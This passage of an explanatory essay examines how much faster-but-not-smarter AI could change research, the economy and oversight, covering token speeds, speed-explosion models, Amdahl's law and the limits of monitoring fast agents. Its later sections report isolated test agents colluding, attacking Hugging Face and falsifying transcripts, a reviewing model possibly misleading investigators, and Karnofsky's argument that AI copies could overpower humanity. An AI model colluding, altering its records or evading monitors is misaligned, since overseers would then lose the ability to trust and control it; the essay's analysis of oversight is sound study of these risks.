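By the same measure, a model that writes 75 words a second produces about 375 bits a second, 37 times the typist's rate, if its text is as hard to predict as ordinary English. But neither figure measures how much thinking produced the output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures only how much uncertainty about the result a person removes each second. A grandmaster who takes 20 minutes to choose among 35 legal moves conveys about five bits, or 0.004 bits a second. Her rate is about 2,500 times lower than the typist's, but she isn't thinking that much more slowly.

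### The fastest machines of 2026

OpenAI previewed an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its top speed as 750 tokens a second, which implies about 54 for the standard service. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a blog post from Cerebras, the chipmaker that supplies the hardware, puts Ultrafast at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5, which would put Fable 5 at about 68 tokens a second.

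Smaller models can run much faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis independently measured the speed that VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports for Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The other figures come from KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* and from Willison, including *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026).

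| Model and service | Tokens a second | Times faster than talking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 190 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 250 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (a small coding model) | Over 1,200 | 300 |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras chips | Up to 3,115 | 790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 4,300 |

The model that runs at 17,000 tokens a second is a small one from 2024, and it is far less capable than an expert. Models near the frontier produced text about 10 to 250 times as fast as people talk.

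Models also write a lot of text that nobody reads. Suppose a model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, or 375 words. At 100 tokens a second, the whole process takes 105 seconds, so the model delivers its answer at 214 words a minute, not much faster than a person talks. A person would need time to think too, but people don't put every thought into words, so it isn't clear how many of a model's tokens correspond to a minute of human thought.

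### Whole tasks

Most jobs involve more than writing, so machines' lead on whole tasks is usually smaller. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to fix a fault, nine for thinking and typing and one for waiting while tests run. A machine that thinks and types 100 times faster does that part in about five minutes, but the tests still take an hour, so it finishes the whole job about nine times faster than she does. If its first two attempts fail and it has to repeat everything each time, it is only about three times faster.

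In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues timed AI agents and skilled people on the same computer-based jobs. The agents took 88% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast. That is close to METR's finding that agents could try out solutions to research problems more than ten times as quickly as people. But the agents' work was worse than the people's, and they sometimes invented data, so the time saved is smaller if someone has to correct their work.

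Small delays also matter more as models get faster. An extra second of overhead doubles the response time of a model that answers in one second, but makes little difference to one that takes a minute. When OpenAI introduced Codex-Spark, it reworked the connection between the model and its users. According to *OpenAI ruilt met GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Nvidia in voor Cerebras*, from the Dutch news site Techzine, this cut the overhead of each exchange by 80% and halved the wait for the first token.

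Machines gain some of this back by running continuously. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40 of them, which gives a machine another factor of four. At 100 tokens a second, a machine could write out the reasoning behind one of OpenAI's October mathematics results in 3 to 56 hours, based on Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of its length. A mathematician would need months or years of full-time work to write as much. The machine would be over 1,000 times faster in calendar time if each of its words contributed as much to the result as each of the mathematician's. Its words probably contribute less, since a mathematician can drop a bad idea without writing pages about it.

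So *s* depends on the job. On present evidence, it is around ten for jobs that involve a lot of testing and waiting, and it may reach the hundreds or more for long stretches of pure reasoning.

### The price of serial speed

A company can get more work from a model by running more copies or by making each copy faster. Adding copies is much cheaper.

The reason is memory. Each token depends on the one before it, so the model has to finish one before it can start the next, and for every token the chip must read all the active parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 50 billion of them, each takes up one byte, and the chip can read eight trillion bytes a second. Even if the arithmetic took no time, its top speed would be

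8 trillion ÷ 50 billion = 160 tokens a second

The chip's arithmetic units would be idle for most of that time. Companies keep them busy by *batching*, or processing many conversations together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to compute the next token for, say, a hundred users. If renting the chip costs $10 an hour, a single user at 160 tokens a second pays about $17 per million tokens. If a hundred users share the chip at the same speed, each pays about 17 cents per million. In practice a large batch slows everyone down somewhat, so companies have to trade speed against price.

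To run one conversation faster than 160 tokens a second, which batching can't do, engineers can split the model across several chips that read their shares of it simultaneously, though the chips then lose time exchanging results. Engineers can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in a single step. This works because the large model can check several tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time.

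The fastest services use different memory. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that the memory in ordinary AI chips is dense and fairly cheap, while the kind Cerebras uses is roughly 1,000 times faster but takes up far more space and costs much more. To fit enough of it next to the processors, Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, a disc about 12 inches across that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built its hardware for one model and stored the parameters in only three or six bits each, so there is less to read. Willison expects that adapting such hardware to a new model takes a long time, and developers may have released a better one by then.

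OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing through 2028, in a deal that AI Central values at $10 billion. OpenAI still runs most of its work on ordinary chips, which, according to Techzine, produce the most cost-effective tokens for general use.

Copies can't replace serial speed when each step of a problem depends on the last. If a proof needs a chain of a million tokens, a model that writes 100 a second takes almost three hours, whether one copy is working or a thousand. At 750 a second it takes 22 minutes. When a problem splits into separate parts, a thousand copies may finish it nearly a thousand times faster. Ideas can be tested separately, which is why Claude could use dozens of copies of itself in its August work on the zeta function.

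People can't divide their attention in the same way, so pursuing two lines of thought at once takes two people. In Scientific American, Meister says that human slowness would be less puzzling if the brain could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits a second, and that nobody knows why it can't.

### The fast-thinking dog

These speeds don't help a machine with a problem it can't solve at any speed. Walsh adapted Vinge's example of the sped-up dog to argue that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". He also quoted the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem.

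A dog that thought a thousand times faster still couldn't play chess, because speed doesn't supply a missing ability. The dog is a less useful guide to a machine that already matches an able person, because that machine can play chess or do physics, and extra speed multiplies what it can do.

Walsh added that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and that a higher clock speed might not provide a shortcut. AlphaZero did find a shortcut in chess by practising against itself at high speed. But in skills like nursing or diplomacy, where experience comes from other people, a faster machine may still have to wait for that experience, as humans do.

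### A thousand years of Einstein

Steven Pinker had argued that "general intelligence" was a meaningless idea and that there would be no superintelligence, only better gadgets. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, replied that nearly anyone would call a machine superintelligent if it said whatever Albert Einstein would say but thought a thousand times faster.

Aaronson imagines a machine copy of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about ten years to get from the first to the second, and a thousandth of that is less than four days.) In a year, it would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson chose a copy of a real person so that nobody could call the machine's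 abilities impossible. That choice also makes the example a good model of a world with a human-level ceiling, since the machine would have no ideas beyond the reach of a human mind.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein claimed in the early 1950s that only a world government could save mankind, and Pinker doubted that producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligence. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Scientists succeed by searching the right small subset of theories, and Pinker said this depends on the quality of their intelligence. Finally, he objected that faster thinking would not speed up experiments.

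Aaronson thought the argument about search missed the point, because the machine would start as a copy of Einstein and have his talent for finding shortcuts before anyone sped it up. He is right about the discoveries that Einstein actually made. One commenter, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that the theory behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough Einstein could have discovered special relativity 43 years early.

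It is harder to say what the machine would do in the rest of its thousand years. The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Yet he doubted that such a scientist would have scored any lower than Einstein on an IQ test. If he is right, great discoveries depend on something that speed doesn't provide and ordinary intelligence tests don't measure, and we can't assume that Einstein had an unlimited amount of it.

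After his great work, Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics. A physicist's blog post, 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), says that he made no useful progress, as far as the blogger knows. The blogger's explanation is not old age but that Einstein's background, temperament and interests were right for certain problems, which eventually ran out. A machine thinking a thousand times faster would go through three fruitless decades like these in 11 days.

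Aaronson conceded that a thousand years might not produce much more than the historical Einstein did, but he called that a radical position rather than a reasonable default. Einstein's life alone is little evidence either way, but physicists have often made their best discoveries early and then held on to ideas that younger colleagues abandoned, so the blogger's view doesn't seem radical.

The blogger also thinks that simulating a whole community, with new minds joining it over the years, would solve the problem and restore Aaronson's conclusion. A century of work by many different physicists produced the Standard Model, the modern theory of particles, which Einstein might not have found alone in that time. Aaronson had proposed something similar in his first reply, with fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others working alongside thousands of copies.

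Because this Einstein would be software, the machine's owners could also go back to a version saved in 1905 after 11 days without progress, give it different books to read and start again. It might still pursue the same dead end, but each attempt would take days instead of a career. This combines speed with copying, and it needs no mind better than Einstein's. However, someone would have to recognise that an attempt had failed, which Einstein himself didn't do.

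### When speed turns into better answers

With a deadline, a faster machine can turn some of its speed into quality, as Hutter noted. The simplest way is to try again. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, and a proof checker can recognise a correct solution. If the standard service has time for 20 attempts before the deadline, its chance of success is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

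A service 14 times faster has time for 280 attempts, which raises its chance of success to 94%. Both services run the same model, but a customer who saw only the results would think the faster one was far more capable.

The gain from extra attempts depends on how good the model already is. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, 280 attempts give it about a 0.03% chance of success. If it could never solve the problem, like the dog at a chessboard, no number of attempts will help. If there is no way to check the answers, the model may produce the right one but fail to choose it.

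Extra speed can also be used to run a larger model. Er points out that larger models answer more slowly because they need more computing and more movement of data. A company that gets faster chips can keep the same model and answer sooner, or switch to a larger, cleverer one and answer in the same time as before.

The result of a time test therefore depends on what counts as the machine. If the machine is one model, the 280 attempts count as extra speed, and a person with enough time might catch up. If the machine is whatever a company can run before the deadline, faster hardware can make it more capable, because the company can then run a model that solves problems the old one never would.

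## The pace of change if machines are faster but no smarter

Companies can also use fast machines to design faster ones. If this succeeds, change could speed up enormously even if no machine ever has an idea that a good engineer couldn't have. The speedup depends mainly on how long each round of improvement takes and how much of the work is something other than thinking.

### The speed loop

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and each doubling takes engineers two years of thinking. Now replace the engineers with machine researchers who are exactly as able and who run on the chips they design. The first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next two years of thinking take them one year, and the two after that take six months. The total approaches

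2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so on paper, computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year, though none of the researchers has become more intelligent. Hutter calls growth of this kind a "speed explosion", to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion.

Ray Solomonoff worked out an early version of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), with machines becoming cheaper instead of faster. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once there were as many machine computer scientists as human ones. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later, when $100 million would buy 10,000 such machines. If someone then spent $10 million a year on more of them, his equations gave an infinite number of machines after about 11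 years. Spending $100 million a year shortened this time to 4.6 years, and spending $1 million a year lengthened it to 21.5.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still thought the machine community could grow to a hundred times the size of the human one in those 11 years. To convey the effect, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's advances arriving in one year.

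A real chip development cycle can't keep shrinking, because making and testing a chip takes some minimum time however fast its designer thinks. Suppose that minimum is three months, which would be very quick, since a new factory takes years to build.

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
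| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 6 | – | 8,192 times |

If each doubling of speed takes at least three months, the growth rate levels off at four doublings a year, or 16-fold. When people did the work, computers became about 1.4 times faster each year. If the minimum were a year, speed would double annually, which is still faster than before but hardly an explosion.

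In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls that at seventeen he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, once computers did the research. By 2013, he no longer expected better chips to drive AI self-improvement. He argued that an AI would do better to write more efficient programs or spread to existing computers than to wait for new chips. He also noted that the speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had hardly risen since 2004.

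### Generation time

The *generation time* of such a loop is how long one cycle takes, and Ord argues that most models of self-improving AI neglect it. Finding a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Improving the way developers train a model takes months, and a model can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds. The shortest loops produce limited gains by themselves, because each improves only a small part of the system, and that part soon has little room left to improve.

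Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes a year, and the first makes AI 10 times better, the second 100 times, the third 1,000 times and so on, then after ten years AI is better by a factor of 1 followed by 55 zeros, which is still finite. Cycles can also shrink too slowly. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity.

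He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and he sketches what would happen instead. At first, people do the research and AI improves by a steady percentage each year. As machines take over, the cycles shorten and the yearly percentage rises. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes steady again at a much higher rate, like the 16-fold a year in the table. Finally, AI approaches some limit and levels off.

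If machines could not exceed human-level intelligence, their intelligence would level off early, but their speed and numbers could keep growing. Hutter describes two ways this could happen. Machines could turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until they reached the best design physics allows, or they could turn more and more matter into computers until they ran out of it. Today's computers are very far from both limits.

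Growth can cause trouble without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research a constant ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### More workers, no cleverer

Economists often describe the loop with the equation

A′ = kA^r

In the equation A′ = kA^r, A is how good AI is by some measure, A′ is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r is how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvement. Whenever A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

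| r | If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next two take | What happens to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years, then 8 | Rises by the same amount each year |
| 0.5 | 2.8 years, then 4 | Rises faster than that, but by a shrinking percentage |
| 1 | 2 years, then 2 | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years, then 1 | Becomes infinite after 6.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year, then 6 months | Becomes infinite after 4 years |

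The speed loop is the case where r is 2. The equation doesn't include a generation time, and the infinities in the last two rows would disappear if it set a minimum length for each cycle.

Models of AI progress could track intelligence, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and recent models mostly track efficiency instead. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each as intelligent as before. This is the efficiency explosion that Ord describes. He treats such models as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. If there is a human-level ceiling, they can't, and an efficiency explosion is the only kind of explosion possible.

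In these models r comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

r = 1 + λ − β

The term λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is a half, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The term β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the harder problems.

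Yudkowsky thought that human science gains very little from extra people. The number of scientists rose enormously in the later twentieth century, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, and he thought an extra decade was worth much more than extra scientists. He blamed human institutions for much of this, so machines might cooperate better. Solomonoff expected them to, since he thought that two scientists who could share their thoughts without putting them into words would achieve far more than twice as much as one.

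If extra researchers help as little as Yudkowsky suggests, companies would gain more by using efficiency improvements to speed up each copy of an AI than to run more copies.

### Is r above 1?

Nobody knows, and the best estimates are close to the borderline. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the ratio of λ to β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, meaning researchers and computing together. Efficiency here is how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is

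ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The result is sensitive to the estimate of how fast efficiency grows. Published figures range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort triples each year, the first figure gives a ratio of 0.8 and the second gives 2.1. Ord warns that near the borderline, tiny differences determine whether growth explodes or fades, and that no measurement of AI is precise enough to detect them.

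Even a ratio above 1 wouldn't be enough to start the loop, because AI also has to increase research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI saved engineers any time at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

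4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. To meet the 15% threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by efficiency) would triple in pace by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%.

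This test depends on AI becoming more capable. As models neared a human-level ceiling, each gain in efficiency would add less to their capability, so that part of the loop would eventually stop. The other part would continue, with better software letting the same chips run more researchers, or faster ones.

### Thinkers without chips

More researchers also need more computing, because most ideas in AI need testing and every test uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing for experiments.

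Faster machines might cope with limited computing by running smaller experiments and thinking harder about which ones to run. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from past spending how far labour can replace computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing and with both.

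Some improvements also seem to work only at large scale. One study found that efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, no number of better algorithms would help until someone had enough chips to run them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

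Some gains run out however many chips are available. A program that already uses half of what its hardware can do can run at most twice as fast on that hardware. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own design that it is good at improving, then slows down until it learns to improve the rest.

Even without a feedback loop, the supply of AI labour would grow quickly. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the computing needed to run a human-level worker also fell by two-thirds each year, as the computing needed for training has, the number of such workers would rise

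3.3 × 3 ≈ 10

times a year. Within three years of the first thousand, there would be a million, none of them more intelligent than the first.

### Amdahl's law

How much a million fast workers could change depends on what share of the job is thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task helps only as much as the rest allows. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

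1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time and machines do it 100 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.8% of the original time. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole project takes 20.8% of the original time, making it about 4.8 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
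|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, speeding it up further hardly helps in the first two rows. Shrinking the part of the work that isn't thinking helps much more. If thinking makes up 95% of the work instead of 80%, the overall speed-up more than triples.

Software development already shows this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If activity measures how fast programmers write code, Amdahl's law would imply that writing code was about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks.

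Anthropic's figures also get smaller as the measures get closer to results. Cunningham and colleagues report that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers estimated that their own productivity had risen about fourfold. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. People also tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, and technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 claimed a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times.

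### What stays slow

The share of work that is thinking differs greatly between fields. Yudkowsky put mathematics at one extreme, because the speed of thought is almost its only limit. OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts were in mathematics. He put astronomy and particle physics, which depend on a few enormous instruments, at the other extreme. He wrote that if astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be "twice as frustrated" about the time they get on telescopes.

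He judged the fields in between by whether their equipment sits idle. Astronomers schedule every minute of a telescope's time, but most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. A laboratory that leaves its equipment idle for half the day must be limited mainly by its people, so researchers who thought faster and never slept would speed it up.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the slow part never speeds up. While people did the thinking, nobody gained much from building faster laboratory robots. If thinking took almost no time, the robots would be the slowest part, and investors would spend their money on improving them. Yudkowsky accepted the reply that equipment takes much longer to build than a program takes to rewrite, so a very fast AI might spend much of its time waiting. But he thought the wait might not seem long to human observers. He preferred to picture such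 an AI as a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would work out how to get the most from every experiment and build faster tools as soon as it could.

Some delays come from the thing under study. A trial that tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Suppose a drug needs two years of design and eight years of testing and approval. Machines that think 100 times faster would cut the design to about a week, but patients would still wait just over eight years.

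Many drugs might still arrive at once, because Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes but not how many projects can run side by side. A thousand copies of the machine could design a thousand drugs in the same week, and with enough clinics and volunteers, all the drugs could go into trials together. Medicine would seem unchanged for eight years and then change very quickly.

Approvals, by contrast, are slow because people have to agree. Faster machines could write an application in a minute, but a regulator, a court or a town council would still take months to decide unless it also let machines do some of the deciding. The need for agreement already affects AI itself. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

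### Growth forecasts

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known forecasts of growth with machine workers who are no cleverer than people. He modelled an economy in which anyone can turn computers into workers by running copies of scanned human brains, and concluded that the world economy would double every few months. In another forecast, which Yudkowsky cites, he put the doubling time at between a month and a year.

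The mechanism doesn't require exceptional intelligence. Suppose a machine worker costs $60,000 to build and earns its owner $60,000 a year after running costs. If owners spend the earnings on more machine workers, the machine workforce doubles every year, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Each machine's earnings would fall as machine workers became common, unless factories, mines and power stations multiplied too. But machine workers could build those, and Hanson's forecasts depend on their doing so.

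He also argued from history, as Hutter summarises. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 280 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. There have been only two such jumps, and the figures for prehistory are rough, so the argument shows that such accelerations have happened but not that another is due.

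Sceptical forecasts are lower by orders of magnitude. Daron Acemoglu, another economist, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied his estimates of the share of all tasks that companies would find it profitable to hand over to AI (about 5%) and the average saving on each (about 14%). By Amdahl's law, productivity would rise by only about 5% even if machines did those tasks for nothing.

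Executives have similar expectations. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Hanson and the sceptics disagree less about economics than it appears from these numbers. Acemoglu and the executives were considering AI that does a small part of the work, while Hanson assumed machines that can do any job a person can. Either assumption is compatible with a human-level ceiling, which limits how clever machines can get but not how many kinds of work they can do.

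Machines might also succeed at only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but not at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. AI research could then speed up greatly while economic growth barely changed. If machines did 95% of the world's work 100 times faster and people did the rest at the usual speed, output could rise about 17-fold, and nearly everyone with a job would be working on the remaining 5%.

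## Oversight, power and competition if machines are faster but no smarter

Even if machines did most of the world's work, people might want to keep checking it themselves. If machines were no smarter than humans, people could in principle do this by recording the machines' thoughts and replaying them slowly, as Hutter suggested. He expected this to work only for a while, because the observers would fall further and further behind and their equipment would eventually be too slow to record the thoughts at all. After that, they could measure only crude statistics about the machines' activity.

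People who tried to oversee today's models by reading all their output would fall behind almost at once. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces as much text in a day as a person can read in 54 working days.

### Fifty-four thousand readers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each writing 100 tokens, or 75 words, every second. In a day they write

1,000 × 75 × 86,400 ≈ 6.5 billion words

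A person who reads 252 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 121,000 words, so to keep up the company would need

6.5 billion ÷ 121,000 ≈ 54,000 full-time readers

If each reader costs $200 a day, the company would spend almost $11 million a day on reading. If the model costs $10 per million tokens, the writing would cost about $86,000 a day. Real agents would write less because they are idle part of the time while programs run, but even at a tenth of the rate, the company would need 5,400 readers.

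Hiring the readers wouldn't be enough, because each would see only a tiny fraction of the messages. If twenty agents worked on a plan together, their messages might go to twenty different readers, none of whom would recognise the plan. The readers would have to write reports for other people to read and compare.

People don't always need to read everything. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical result without anyone following the argument, and two groups used this method to confirm the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in a day. Most work has no such checker, so a company has to find another way to read less.

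### Samples, machine reviewers and delays

The simplest way is to read a random sample. Reading 1% of the output would take about 540 people. If an agent does something harmful once, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. If agents do it 300 times, the chance that the readers see at least one case is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Sampling therefore catches common faults but misses rare ones, and a single rare action might do the most damage. Sampling is even worse at catching a plan spread across several messages. If a reader must see five particular messages to understand the plan, the chance that all five are in a 1% sample is one in ten billion.

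Companies can also use machines to review other machines' work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for this in programming. If agents write code and people have to approve it, the queue grows as the agents get faster, and hurried reviewers start approving changes as a formality. For example, if agents submit 100 changes a day and the staff can properly review 60, 1,200 changes will be waiting after 30 days. The paper proposes that a separate agent review each change and that people step in only when that agent is unsure or the change is especially risky.

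OpenAI already uses machine review for its own coding agents. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months, and that no real run triggered the highest level of alarm. The system reviews each run within 30 minutes after it ends, so it can warn people about a harmful action but can't prevent it. In those 30 minutes, a fast agent could write 135,000 more words, which is more than a person can read in a working day.

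When machines review the work, people no longer see most of it directly. They see only what the reviewer flags, including false alarms. Suppose 100 runs out of ten million are harmful, and the reviewer flags 99 of them but also one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff must then sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find the 99 real cases. If they lower the reviewer's sensitivity, they will have less to read but miss more harmful runs.

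A human-level ceiling would make machine review safer in one respect. If capability keeps rising, a company may have to use an older, trusted model to check a newer, more capable one. At a ceiling, the reviewer could be as capable as any model it checked. The reviewer could still share the blind spots of the agents it was reviewing, especially if they were copies of the same model.

Deliberate delays suit a ceiling best because human reviewers' main problem would be a lack of time. An agent could think freely but have to wait for a person to understand and approve any step that spent money, released a program or changed a safeguard. Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours and an agent one hour. If the agent has to stop four times and wait five hours each time, it will take 21 hours, so it will be about twice as fast as the person instead of 40 times as fast. Any company that insisted on such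 delays would lose most of its advantage to rivals that didn't, so strict delays probably need a law or an agreement among competitors.

Ord lists similar measures for AI systems that improve their successors, including limits on monthly gains in capability and compulsory pauses at set levels. Once models had reached a ceiling, a limit on capability would no longer restrict anything. A rule meant to slow machines down would have to limit their speed, their numbers or the computing power they use.

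### Twelve hundred agents

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is to reconstruct what a large group of agents has done. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it had meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

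Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

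The model that read the transcripts had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases they found were small and obvious. Slow replay depends on an accurate recording, which is harder to guarantee if the machines can alter it.

In METR's account, the investigators struggled because there was so much to read and because individual messages made little sense without the rest. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents had ideas too deep for people to understand. In these respects, the incident resembles how oversight would work if machines were faster than people but no smarter.

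### Outnumbered by equals

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that machines no cleverer than people could still overpower them. His 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that AI systems around the world coordinate against humanity and asks only whether they could win, leaving why they would do so to later posts.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He used estimates of 10^30 operations to train the first human-level system and 10^14 a second to run one copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the computers that trained the system could run

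10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 310 million copies

for a year. That is more than a hundred times as many as there are people in the American armed forces, reserves included. If the copies had the skills of highly paid scientists and engineers, they could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thought this could quickly produce a population of billions. He compared the result to a vast and growing number of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

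The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, there would be about three million copies at the start, a workforce the size of a very large company's.

Cold Takes argues that people might not be able to stop the machines by turning off the servers, because the machines could recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them and could build up their strength before anyone recognised the danger. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions also give warnings and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly.

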